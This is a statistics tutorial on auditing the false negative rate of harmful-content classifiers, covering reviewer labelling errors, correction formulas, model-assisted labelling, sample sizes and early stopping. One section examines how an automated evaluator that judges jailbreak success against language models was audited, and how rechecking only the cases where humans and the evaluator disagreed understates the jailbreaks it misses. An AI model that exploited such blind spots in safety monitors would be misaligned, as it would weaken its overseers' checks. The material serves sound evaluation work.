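Suppose reviewers label 10,000 random items for an audit, of which 100 are truly harmful. The classifier catches 95 of those 100, so its true FNR is 5%. The reviewers recognise all 100 harmful items but also mislabel 99 (1%) of the 9,900 harmless items as harmful. The classifier allows nearly all of those 99, and they are counted as misses. The audit therefore appears to show about 104 misses among 199 harmful items, an FNR of about 52%.

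With a uniform prior, the BEE is also 52%, and its posterior standard deviation is only 3.5 percentage points. A Beta(1, 49) prior lowers the estimate to 42%, but more labels would move it back towards 52%. If reviewers made this mistake on only 0.1% of harmless items, the apparent FNR would still be 14%. To keep it below 6%, they would have to make the mistake on no more than about one in 9,300 harmless items.

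An error rate of 1% isn't pessimistic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared single crowd raters of news comments with the majority of the other raters. Among comments the majority called non-toxic, a single rater called 6% toxic if they didn't contain the word "you", and 10% if they contained it four or more times. Toxicity is vaguer than many written policies, so raters applying those policies may make fewer mistakes, but an error rate of 6% would raise the apparent FNR in the example to 86%.

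Reviewers also label some harmful items as safe. If they overlook 30% of the harmful items the classifier caught and 30% of those it missed, the estimated FNR stays the same on average, but the audit has fewer harmful items. The estimate will be too low if reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle items as the classifier. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of 100 harmful items because they use coded language. If reviewers recognise all 80 items it caught but only five of the 20 it missed, the apparent FNR is 5/85, or about 6%, when the true rate is 20%.

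### A field experiment on rare events

People miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous "blast" cells. They first reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average when only 10% of the images showed one.

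Majority votes made this slightly worse. If three people are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p whenever p is below one half. Here p is 48.9% for a blast image, and the formula gives 48.4%.

The field experiment had 290 participants on DiagnosUs, a crowdsourcing platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The images to be labelled made up two-thirds of the total, and 20% of them showed blasts. Participants received feedback on the correct answer for the other third. Epping and colleagues varied the share of blasts among the feedback images (20% or 50%) and asked participants for either a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

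With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of blasts and wrongly called 10–15% of the other cells blasts. Raising the share to 50% reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image still missed 28% of blasts in the 20% condition. The best result in that condition, about 9% misses and about 3% false alarms, came from averaging nine probabilities and recalibrating them against the feedback images, both for each person and for the group.

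These remedies suit a first pass that looks for possible misses, but an auditor can't use the resulting labels directly. In the audit of 10,000 items, a 3% false-alarm rate would create 297 false misses and an apparent FNR of about 76%. Reviewers may also overlook even more positives in that audit, because prevalence is 1%, compared with 20% in the experiment.

### Why rechecking only disagreements lowers the measured error

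An obvious remedy is to recheck the cases where the reviewer and the classifier disagree. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard* for an automated evaluator that decides whether a jailbreak attempt on a language model succeeded. The evaluator is the classifier being audited, and a miss is a successful jailbreak that it doesn't recognise.

Five red-teaming experts labelled 600 responses and judged 260 to be successful jailbreaks. The evaluator had missed 74 of these, an FNR of 28.5%. Reviewers then relabelled all 84 disagreements without seeing the evaluator's verdict or the first label. They confirmed 58 of the 74 apparent misses and reversed 16. They also decided that two of the ten apparent false alarms were real jailbreaks. These corrections lowered the FNR to 58/246, or 23.6%. According to the first labels, the evaluator had missed all five successful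 jailbreaks among the responses from GPT-5.5. The reviewers reversed all five labels, so that model had no successful jailbreaks in the sample.

The blind relabelling was good practice and removed real mistakes. But rechecking only the disagreements can lower the measured FNR and cannot raise it. Relabelling an apparent miss as safe removes a miss, and relabelling an apparent false alarm as a jailbreak adds a catch. Mistakes whose correction would raise the FNR are among the agreements, which nobody rechecked. These are the 330 responses labelled safe by both the human and the classifier, and the 186 labelled jailbroken by both. If 17 of the 330 were really jailbreaks, the FNR would be back at 28.5%.

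A second expert's labels for a fifth of the sample suggest how many mistakes remain. The two experts' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), which implies that they disagreed on about one response in ten. If they made independent mistakes at equal rates, each was wrong about 5% of the time, which would mean about 31 mistakes in the 600 responses. The recheck found 18. Spreading the other 13 evenly over the agreements would put the FNR at about 27%.

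Medical researchers call rechecking only the disagreements discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against it in its guidance on diagnostic tests. In the agency's example, a new test misses seven of 51 people with a disease, or 14%. Measured against an imperfect older test, it appears to miss 9%. After a perfect test settles only the disagreements, it appears to miss 2%, because the older test missed six of the same people and they were never rechecked. Even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. The FDA says that an unbiased estimate also requires rechecking at least some of the agreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* takes a safer course by reporting the outcomes of 86 retested disagreements without changing any of the original results.

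### Correcting for known error rates

If the auditor knows how often reviewers err, the Rogan–Gladen formula from epidemiology can correct the counts. Let Se be the share of harmful items that reviewers recognise, Sp the share of harmless items that they call harmless, and p the share of all items that they call harmful. The true harmful share is then

e = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The auditor applies this correction separately to flagged and allowed items. In the example, reviewers called 104 of 9,905 allowed items harmful, so p is 1.05%. With Se = 1 and Sp = 0.99, e is 0.05%, or five items, and the FNR is again 5%.

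This works only because the auditor's assumed error rate is exactly right. If the auditor assumed 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give 15 misses and an FNR of 14%. At 1.1%, it would give minus five misses.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula's large-sample variance. With n allowed items, and reference sets of n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful items for measuring the reviewers' errors, it is about

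[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − e)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + e² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Even with known error rates, the corrected number of misses has a standard error of 10. The standard error rises to 33 if Sp is measured on 1,000 harmless reference items, and to 14 if it is measured on 10,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* proposes dividing the reference labels between the two classes in a way that shortens the interval. In this audit, nearly all of the labels should go to harmless items.

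Published reference sets can be far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* applies the formula to an AI model's judgements of whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the exact 95% interval for its error rate on dissimilar pairs runs from 0.7% to 9%. That much uncertainty would make an FNR estimate at 1% prevalence meaningless.

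Error rates also change with the material. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured Se + Sp − 1 for an AI judge marking biology answers and found 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The correction divides by this quantity, so a value of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Using one model's correction for the other can also reverse a comparison between them. An auditor therefore shouldn't apply reviewers' error rates from flagged items to allowed ones.

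A Bayesian model puts priors on Se and Sp as well as on the FNR. An allowed item receives a harmful label with probability e × Se + (1 − e)(1 − Sp). The posterior averages over all the unknowns, so it can't produce a negative number of misses. In simulations, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* found less bias with this approach than with Rogan–Gladen. The table shows approximate results for the example, assuming a uniform prior on the FNR and reviewers who recognise all harmful items.

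| Treatment of false harmful labels | Reference items | Estimated FNR | Posterior standard deviation (points) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers make none | 0 | 6% | 2.3 | 10% |
| Auditor ignores them | 0 | 52% | 3.5 | 58% |
| Error rate known to be 1% | 0 | 9% | 6 | 20% |
| 100 errors in reference set | 10,000 | 11% | 7 | 24% |
| 10 errors in reference set | 1,000 | 18% | 11 | 36% |

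Doubling the number of labels still leaves a posterior three times as wide as perfect labels would give. Reference items also take more work than ordinary ones, because someone has to establish the right answer first. The posterior widens less when the condition is common. In one round of 503 cattle tests in *Bayesian Modeling of Bovine Tuberculosis Prevalence for Enhanced Estimation and Control*, the interval for prevalence was 26% to 37% with fixed error rates and 23% to 48% with priors on those rates.

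No such model can detect harm that both the reviewer and the classifier missed. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* simulates two tests on 20,000 people at 1% prevalence, where nobody checks the people who test negative on both. The first test's true sensitivity is 60%. Its 95% interval was 50% to 69% with informative priors on all the error rates, but 2% to 96% with informative priors on specificity alone. The first interval was narrower mostly because of the researchers' assumptions about sensitivity.

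### Double labelling and adjudication

Correcting the labels often takes less work than correcting for their error rate. In the example, a second reviewer could recheck only the 199 items that the first called harmful, whether or not the classifier flagged them. Labelling every item twice would take 10,000 extra labels, and an adjudicator would then have to settle about 196 disagreements. If the second reviewer errs independently at the same 1% rate, the recheck leaves only about one of the 99 false labels. With a uniform prior, the estimate is then 6.8% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is almost as precise as with perfect labels.

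The main weakness of a second review is that both reviewers may well misread an ambiguous policy in the same way. If the second reviewer repeats 30% of the first's mistakes, about 30 false misses remain and the apparent FNR is 27%. An adjudicator who knows the policy well should therefore settle the label of each apparent miss without seeing the classifier's decision. If some items remain ambiguous, the auditor can report two FNRs, one counting those items as harmful and the other counting them as harmless.

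Finding overlooked harm takes much more work, because it is hidden among the 9,801 items that the first reviewer called harmless. If a second reviewer rechecks 500 of them at random and finds no harm, the 9,801 could still contain about 57 misses, and the FNR could be as high as 40%. Ruling out five or more misses with 95% confidence would take about 4,400 rechecks, all by someone who can recognise harm that the first reviewer missed.

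### Labels from a stronger model

A stronger AI model can label far more items than people can. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the model's bias. For the harmful share of allowed items, the estimate is

average model label on the other items − average of (model label − human label) on the human-labelled items.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the model's labels using the human ones. If the model labels 0.9% of both the human-labelled items and the other items as harmful, but people label 0.5% of the human-labelled items as harmful, the estimate is 0.5%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's labels a weight, which is close to zero if they are uninformative. The auditor can make the same kind of estimate for flagged items and combine the two shares into a false negative rate (FNR). Chen and colleagues proved that PPI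 has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen.

Arawjo measured the gain as an effective number of human labels,

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of human labels, N the total number of items, and ρ the correlation between human and model labels. In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made the human sample worth about 1.5 times its size, and 0.6 made it worth about 2.3 times. At 0.2 there was sometimes almost no gain. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels, but 30 random allowed items would usually contain no misses at all.

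For an FNR, the correlation that matters most is the one among allowed items. On the invented platform with 100,000 posts, 0.5% of allowed posts are harmful. The formula then gives these gains for estimating the number of misses, if the model labels far more posts than people do:

| Misses the model recognises | Harmless allowed posts it calls harmful | ρ² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.64 | 2.8 |
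| 80% | 1% | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.1 |

The last row describes a model that tends to miss the same kinds of posts as the classifier. It may agree with people on well over 99% of allowed posts, but it detects few of the classifier's misses, so people still have to find them.

Shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that AI judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Adding more judges may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent votes, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. An average correlation of 0.44 between the judges' errors is enough to reduce nine votes to about two, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44)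 is about 2.

Yue found that all seven tested models mistook the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without the word and 51% of those that used it four or more times. Toxicity fell slightly as reply threads got deeper according to the human labels, but rose according to Haiku's. A standard correction that assumed constant error rates more than doubled the false rise.

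PPI removes such bias on average, but its intervals can be too narrow in small audits. In Yue's simulated audits of trends like this one, 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value as little as 55% of the time. Rare misses create a similar risk for an FNR. Suppose people label 1,000 allowed posts on the invented platform, and the model recognises 80% of misses. There is then a 37% chance that the human sample contains none of the misses the model overlooks, in which case the correction can't account for them. Arawjo warns that if the model agrees with every label in the human sample, PPI treats the model as perfect, and suggests adding two imaginary disagreements, one in each direction.

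PPI also assumes the human labels are correct. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless items as harmful, PPI will move even a perfect model's estimate towards an FNR of 52%. The auditor should therefore have a second person check the items labelled harmful in the human sample before using the sample to correct a model's estimate.

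## How many labels are needed

The number of labels an audit needs depends mainly on how many harmful items it must include, since a classifier can only miss items that are harmful. An auditor should therefore first work out how many harmful items the intended claim requires, and then how many labels it will take to find them.

### Claims after no misses

A classifier with an FNR of b catches m harmful items in a row with probability (1 − b)^m. When this probability is at most 5%, an audit with no misses supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the FNR is below b. Reaching 5% takes about 3/b harmful items.

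| Claim | Harmful items needed, no misses | With a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| FNR below 10% | 29 | 28 |
| FNR below 5% | 59 | 58 |
| FNR below 1% | 299 | 298 |
| FNR below 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,994 |

With a uniform prior, the audit needs one fewer harmful item. After m harmful items without a miss, the posterior for the miss rate is Beta(1, m + 1), so the exponent in the formula is m + 1 instead of m.

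These are the smallest audits that can support each claim, but good classifiers often fail them. When the limit is 5%, a classifier with a true FNR of 2% passes only if it catches all 59 items, which has a probability of 0.98^59, or 30%. A classifier with a true FNR of 0.5% still fails about a quarter of the time. A single labelling mistake can also make a perfect classifier fail.

### Plans that allow some misses

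An auditor can avoid most of these false alarms by labelling more items and allowing a few misses. For each plan in the next table, a pass gives 95% confidence that the FNR is below 5%. The last two columns give the probability that a classifier passes.

| Misses allowed | Harmful items | Passes if the true FNR is 1% | Passes if the true FNR is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
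| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% |
| 6 | 234 | 99% | 81% |

A classifier with an FNR of 2% needs an audit four times the minimum size to have an 80% chance of passing. The auditor has to choose the audit plan before seeing any results.

Sample sizes between two rows of the table waste labels. An audit of 92 harmful items still allows no misses, and a classifier with an FNR of 2% would pass it only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for 59 items. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) reports the same pattern in legal document searches, where reviewers may have to show that they found at least 80% of the relevant documents. A sample of 14 relevant documents allows no misses, 22 allow one and 30 allow two. A sample of 23 to 29 requires more labels than one of 22 but still allows only one miss.

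The required sample size depends heavily on how far the true FNR is below the limit. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculates how many critical cases a medical test set needs to show an FNR below 9% (recall above 91%) on those cases. For at least an 80% chance of passing with two-sided 95% intervals, it needs 145 critical cases if the true FNR is 3%, 365 if it is 5%, and 1,535 if it is 7%. An operator who expects an FNR only just below the limit should probably improve the classifier before paying for an audit.

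Each claim needs its own sample. *KinyaMed* requires the 365 cases in each language. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend analysing a benchmark's subtasks separately. To show an FNR below 5% in each of the EU's 24 official languages, an auditor would need at least 1,416 harmful items.

Near-copies, such as posts from one spam campaign, count only partly towards these totals. The rows in *KinyaMed* come from a small set of seed phrases, so its effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of rows.

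### Estimating the rate

An operator may want to know the FNR itself, for example to see whether it has changed since last year. Suppose the standard error should be no more than one-fifth of the FNR. Setting √(FNR × (1 − FNR) / m) equal to FNR/5 gives

m = 25 × (1 − FNR) / FNR.

Estimating a false negative rate (FNR) with a relative standard error of 20% takes 100 labelled harmful items if the FNR is 20%, 475 if it is 5% and 2,475 if it is 1%. In each case, the audit will find between 20 and 25 misses on average. The relative precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of misses, so lower rates need more labels. Fitting a curve to the classifier's scores can reduce these numbers, but only if the curve has the right shape in the tail.

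A stricter target requires many more labels. *SCARCE* (2026), which presents a method for estimating rare failures of AI systems, gives the number of samples needed with plain random sampling as about 100 divided by the failure rate, for a standard error of one-tenth of the rate. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, that is ten million samples. An existing alternative, subset simulation, reaches the rare failures through a series of steps, each with a probability of about one in ten, and multiplies the probabilities together. This takes about 100,000 samples. That can be practical when a computer generates and checks every sample, but it is far too many for people to label.

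### From harmful items to labels

If the auditor draws items at random, the average number of labels is the number of harmful items divided by the prevalence.

| Aim | Harmful items | Labels at 10% prevalence | Labels at 1% | Labels at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR below 10%, no misses | 29 | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| FNR below 5%, no misses | 59 | 590 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| FNR below 5%, up to six misses | 234 | 2,340 | 23,400 | 234,000 |
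| FNR below 1%, no misses | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 | 299,000 |
| FNR below 0.1%, no misses | 2,995 | 29,950 | 299,500 | 2,995,000 |
| Estimate an FNR of 20% to within 4 points | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Estimate an FNR of 5% to within 1 point | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 | 475,000 |
| Estimate an FNR of 1% to within 0.2 points | 2,475 | 24,750 | 247,500 | 2,475,000 |

"To within" here means one standard error. Sampling flagged and allowed items separately makes little difference to these totals when the audit finds few or no misses.

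At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 5,900 items contains 59 harmful ones on average, but often fewer. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least 59 needs about 7,200 labels. Alternatively, the auditor can keep labelling until they find the 59th harmful item. This doesn't bias the result, because the decision to stop depends on how many items are harmful, not on how many the classifier missed.

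Expert labels can make even the smallest of these audits unaffordable. Bowyer and colleagues cite a dataset of 510 legal contracts whose annotation cost an estimated $2 million, or about $4,000 per contract. Labelling a social media post is far cheaper, but it may not be much cheaper to judge whether a long technical conversation helps someone build a weapon.

### How many labels a prior saves

If the beta prior is correct, using it reduces the number of labelled harmful items needed by the prior's weight, A. Averaged over the prior, the counting estimator has a mean-square error of V/m, where m is the number of harmful items in the audit and V is the average of FNR × (1 − FNR) under the prior. The Bayesian estimate has an average mean-square error of V/(m + A), so an audit of m harmful items with the prior has the same average error as an audit of m + A items without it.

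A prior weight of 10 reduces the number of harmful items an auditor needs from 100 to 90. At 1% prevalence, this saves about 1,000 random labels. But the same prior saves only ten of the 475 harmful items needed to estimate an FNR of 5%. A prior makes a large difference only when its weight is close to or greater than the number of harmful items in the audit, and then about half the evidence or more comes from the prior.

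A correct prior can increase the number of items needed to establish an upper bound. A 5% limit on the FNR requires 59 harmful items without a miss. Beta(1, 49) cuts this to ten, but Beta(2, 8) raises it to 84 because its mean is 20%, so it takes more evidence to establish that the FNR is below 5%. An auditor who trusts only part of a prior saves fewer labels, as the worst-case calculations showed.

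### Planning for imperfect reviewers

Mohl and colleagues made similar calculations for their AI scanners, which look for flaws in tests of AI agents. They first asked how many transcripts someone must check, without finding a violation, to rule out a violation rate of 5%. A reviewer who recognises a share Se of violations finds one in a random transcript with probability 0.05 × Se, so the number n must satisfy

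(1 − 0.05 × Se)^n ≤ 0.05.

A perfect reviewer needs 59 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues assumed that human reviewers recognise 80% of violations and AI scanners 50%, so people need about 75 transcripts and scanners about 120. They also assumed that there are no false alarms, because someone verifies every reported violation. For a violation rate of 2.5%, they give 99 transcripts for a perfect reviewer and 199 for a scanner, but these figures match a rate of 3%. The correct figures for 2.5% are 119 and 239.

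These numbers are for violations as a share of all transcripts, so they don't apply to a false negative rate (FNR). The calculation also requires knowing the sensitivity (Se).

Estimating how many violations a scanner misses is closer to an FNR audit, and Mohl and colleagues found it the most demanding task. They calculated that 100 confirmed violations would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 85% (an FNR of 15%) to within about 8.5 percentage points. If 10% of transcripts contained a violation, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 violations.

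Reviewers struggled to reach 100 confirmed violations even though they deliberately reviewed more of the transcripts that the scanners had flagged. After grading 742 transcripts across four kinds of flaw, they had confirmed 62 violations of one kind and between 10 and 20 of each of the others. One scanner caught nine of the ten confirmed broken-tool violations. The weighted estimate of its false negative rate was still 26% (95% interval 0% to 58%), because the one violation it missed represented several transcripts that nobody had reviewed.

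### Labelling until the estimate is accurate enough

The audits described so far use a fixed number of labels. Dalton proposes censored sampling, in which the researcher labels one item at a time until the sample-conditioned MSE of the Bayesian error estimate is at or below a target. The researcher starts by training a classifier on a small sample and calculating the MSE, then retrains the classifier and recalculates the MSE after each new label. An auditor of a finished classifier would skip the training.

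Censored sampling is appealing because some samples are more informative than others. The researcher sets the expected accuracy of the estimate but doesn't know in advance how many labels it will take, unlike with a fixed sample size, where the number of labels is known but the accuracy isn't.

Dalton tested the method on simulated Gaussian data in nine settings, with one million samples in each. The target RMS for each setting was the average achieved with a fixed sample of 60 items. Censored sampling reached a slightly lower RMS in every setting, with average sample sizes between 39 and 61. The sample size fell most with one feature and a tight, correct prior. The smaller samples also produced worse classifiers in that setting, with an average true error of 29% instead of 25%, but this drawback doesn't apply to auditing a classifier that is already trained.

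*Application of the Sample-Conditioned MSE to Non-Linear Classification and Censored Sampling* (Dalton, 2013) later added separate accuracy limits for each class. An FNR audit needs such a limit because, when harm is rare, the estimate of overall error can be accurate even if the estimate of the miss rate is poor. The simulations began with two items per class and added four at a time, up to 160. Meeting the limits took an average of 62 items for a standard linear classifier and 36 for a classifier designed to minimise expected error under the posterior.

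Dalton also tried censored sampling on data from 295 breast cancer patients, using flat priors and a target RMS of five percentage points. Over 100,000 runs, the average sample size was 45 patients for one or two genes and 52 for five. The actual RMS was 5.4 points for one gene, 4.7 for two and 4.6 for five. In one run, sampling stopped at 37 patients with an estimated error of 15.0%, while the true error was about 19.8%. A gap of that size is not unusual when the RMS is five points. Dalton notes that the target RMS is guaranteed only on average over all the distributions in the model, not for the one distribution a researcher is studying.

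### How a lucky run ends an audit too early

This limitation is more serious for a low FNR. A run without misses lowers the estimate p, so the posterior variance, p × (1 − p) / (m + A + 1), falls faster than the number of labels alone would justify.

Suppose an auditor uses the Beta(1, 49) prior and plans to stop when the posterior standard deviation is at most 1.5 percentage points. If the classifier misses nothing, the auditor stops after 16 harmful items, with an estimated false negative rate (FNR) of 1.5% and a 95% upper bound of 4.5%. But a classifier with a true FNR of 10% has a 19% chance of catching all of the first 16 items. Estimating an FNR of 10% from the observed miss rate alone, with a standard error of 1.5 points, would take 400 harmful items. With a target of two points, the auditor would stop before labelling anything, because the prior's own standard deviation is 1.96 points.

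A uniform prior gives much better protection. The auditor would then need 64 harmful items without a miss to reach 1.5 points, and a classifier with an FNR of 10% would catch all 64 only about 0.1% of the time.

*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) shows that stopping early can make the reported odds wrong when the true value is fixed or when the analyst chose the prior for convenience. Many Bayesians argue that stopping early is harmless, since the posterior depends on the data and not on the reason for stopping. The paper repeats a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, which collected data until one hypothesis was ten times as probable as the other or the sample reached 25. The reported odds were correct on average. When they favoured a hypothesis by 3.5 to 1, it was true about 3.5 times as often as its rival. But the simulation drew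 the true values from the same prior that the analysis used.

The same distinction applies to the audit that stopped after 16 items. If classifiers' FNRs really followed Beta(1, 49), those that passed the first 16 items would have an average FNR of 1.5%, as reported, but an individual operator's classifier could still have an FNR of 10%.

Repeated testing also weakens a conventional audit. Suppose an auditor tries the plans for 59, 93, 124, 153 and 181 harmful items in turn, adding items each time and stopping at the first pass. A classifier with an FNR of exactly 5% should pass at most 5% of the time, but it passes 12% of the time. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar problem in document searches that continue until a random sample of the unread documents contains nothing relevant. An operator might also test repeatedly by retraining a classifier after each failed audit. If retraining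 leaves the FNR at 5%, the classifier has a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten separate 59-item audits.

There are simple ways to stop early without these problems:

- The auditor can stop as soon as the number of misses exceeds the plan's limit, because the classifier can no longer pass.
- An auditor who wants to check the results five times can require 99% confidence each time. The chance of wrongly passing a classifier at the limit is then at most 5% overall, though passing at the first check takes 90 harmful items without a miss.
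- For an estimate, the auditor can continue until the posterior standard deviation is one-fifth of the estimate. This takes about 25 misses, including the prior's imaginary ones, so a run without misses can't end the audit. It does need an upper limit on labels, since a very good classifier might take far too long to produce 25 misses.

### An audit with 500 labels

On the invented platform with 100,000 posts, an auditor who labelled 500 at random would find about five harmful ones. Sampling flagged and allowed posts separately doesn't help enough. If the auditor labelled 400 allowed posts and found no misses, the FNR could still be as high as 60%. An audit of this size can't show that a classifier works well at 1% prevalence, so this example uses a stream with a higher share of harmful posts.

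Suppose a service screens messages from new accounts, and about 10% of those messages are scams. According to the service's logs, the classifier flags 10% of messages. Earlier checks suggest a precision of about 90%, so the scams it catches make up about 9% of all messages. The operator wants to show with 95% probability that the FNR is below 20%.

The auditor chooses the Beta(2, 8) prior because earlier versions missed about a fifth of scams. It gives a 56% probability to an FNR below 20%. Following Webber's advice on dividing labels, the auditor draws 100 flagged messages and 400 allowed ones at random. Webber warns that this split makes the precision estimate less accurate, but that matters little here.

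Before labelling, the auditor calculates the posterior for each possible number of misses. The classifier will pass if the 400 allowed messages contain at most five scams. Under this rule, a classifier with a true FNR of 5% passes 98% of the time, one with 10% passes 71% of the time, and one with 20% passes 6% of the time. The auditor records the rule and the prior, and agrees to label all 500 messages regardless of the early results.

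The first reviewer labels 93 of the flagged messages and nine of the allowed ones as scams. A second reviewer rechecks these 102 messages without seeing the classifier's decisions, and confirms 90 of the flagged messages and four of the allowed ones as scams. Without this check, the classifier would have failed the audit because of the nine apparent misses.

Four scams in 400 allowed messages is 1%. Allowed messages are 90% of the total, so missed scams make up about 0.9% of all messages. Caught scams make up another 9%. The counting estimate of the FNR is therefore 0.9 / 9.9, or 9.1%. The auditor then applies Bayes' rule over a grid of possible FNRs, as in the earlier example with flagged and allowed items, and repeats the calculation with two other priors.

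| Prior on the FNR | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 8), chosen in advance | 10.7% | 17.7% |
| Uniform | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Beta(1, 49) | 5.4% | 9.6% |

With the chosen prior, the posterior standard deviation is 3.9 percentage points, and the probability that the FNR is below 20% is 98%. The uniform prior leads to the same decision, as does Webber's method, which gives an estimate of 9.9% and an upper bound of 17.5%. Beta(1, 49) would have supported a stronger claim, but under that prior the probability of finding four or more misses is only about 4%, so the auditor has good reason to distrust it.

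These calculations treat the precision as exactly 90%. With 90 scams among 100 flagged messages, the true precision could be as low as 82%, which would raise the upper bound to about 19%. Overlooked scams are a bigger concern. Nobody rechecked the 391 allowed messages that the first reviewer called harmless, and two more scams among them would have brought the total to six, enough for the classifier to fail.

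The auditor reports an estimated FNR of 11% and a 95% probability that it is below 18%, for this version of the classifier, at this threshold, on that month's messages from new accounts. The auditor also reports the counts from both samples, the prior, the result under the uniform prior, and the warning about overlooked scams. The auditor doesn't claim that the FNR is below 10%, because the probability of that is only 46%.
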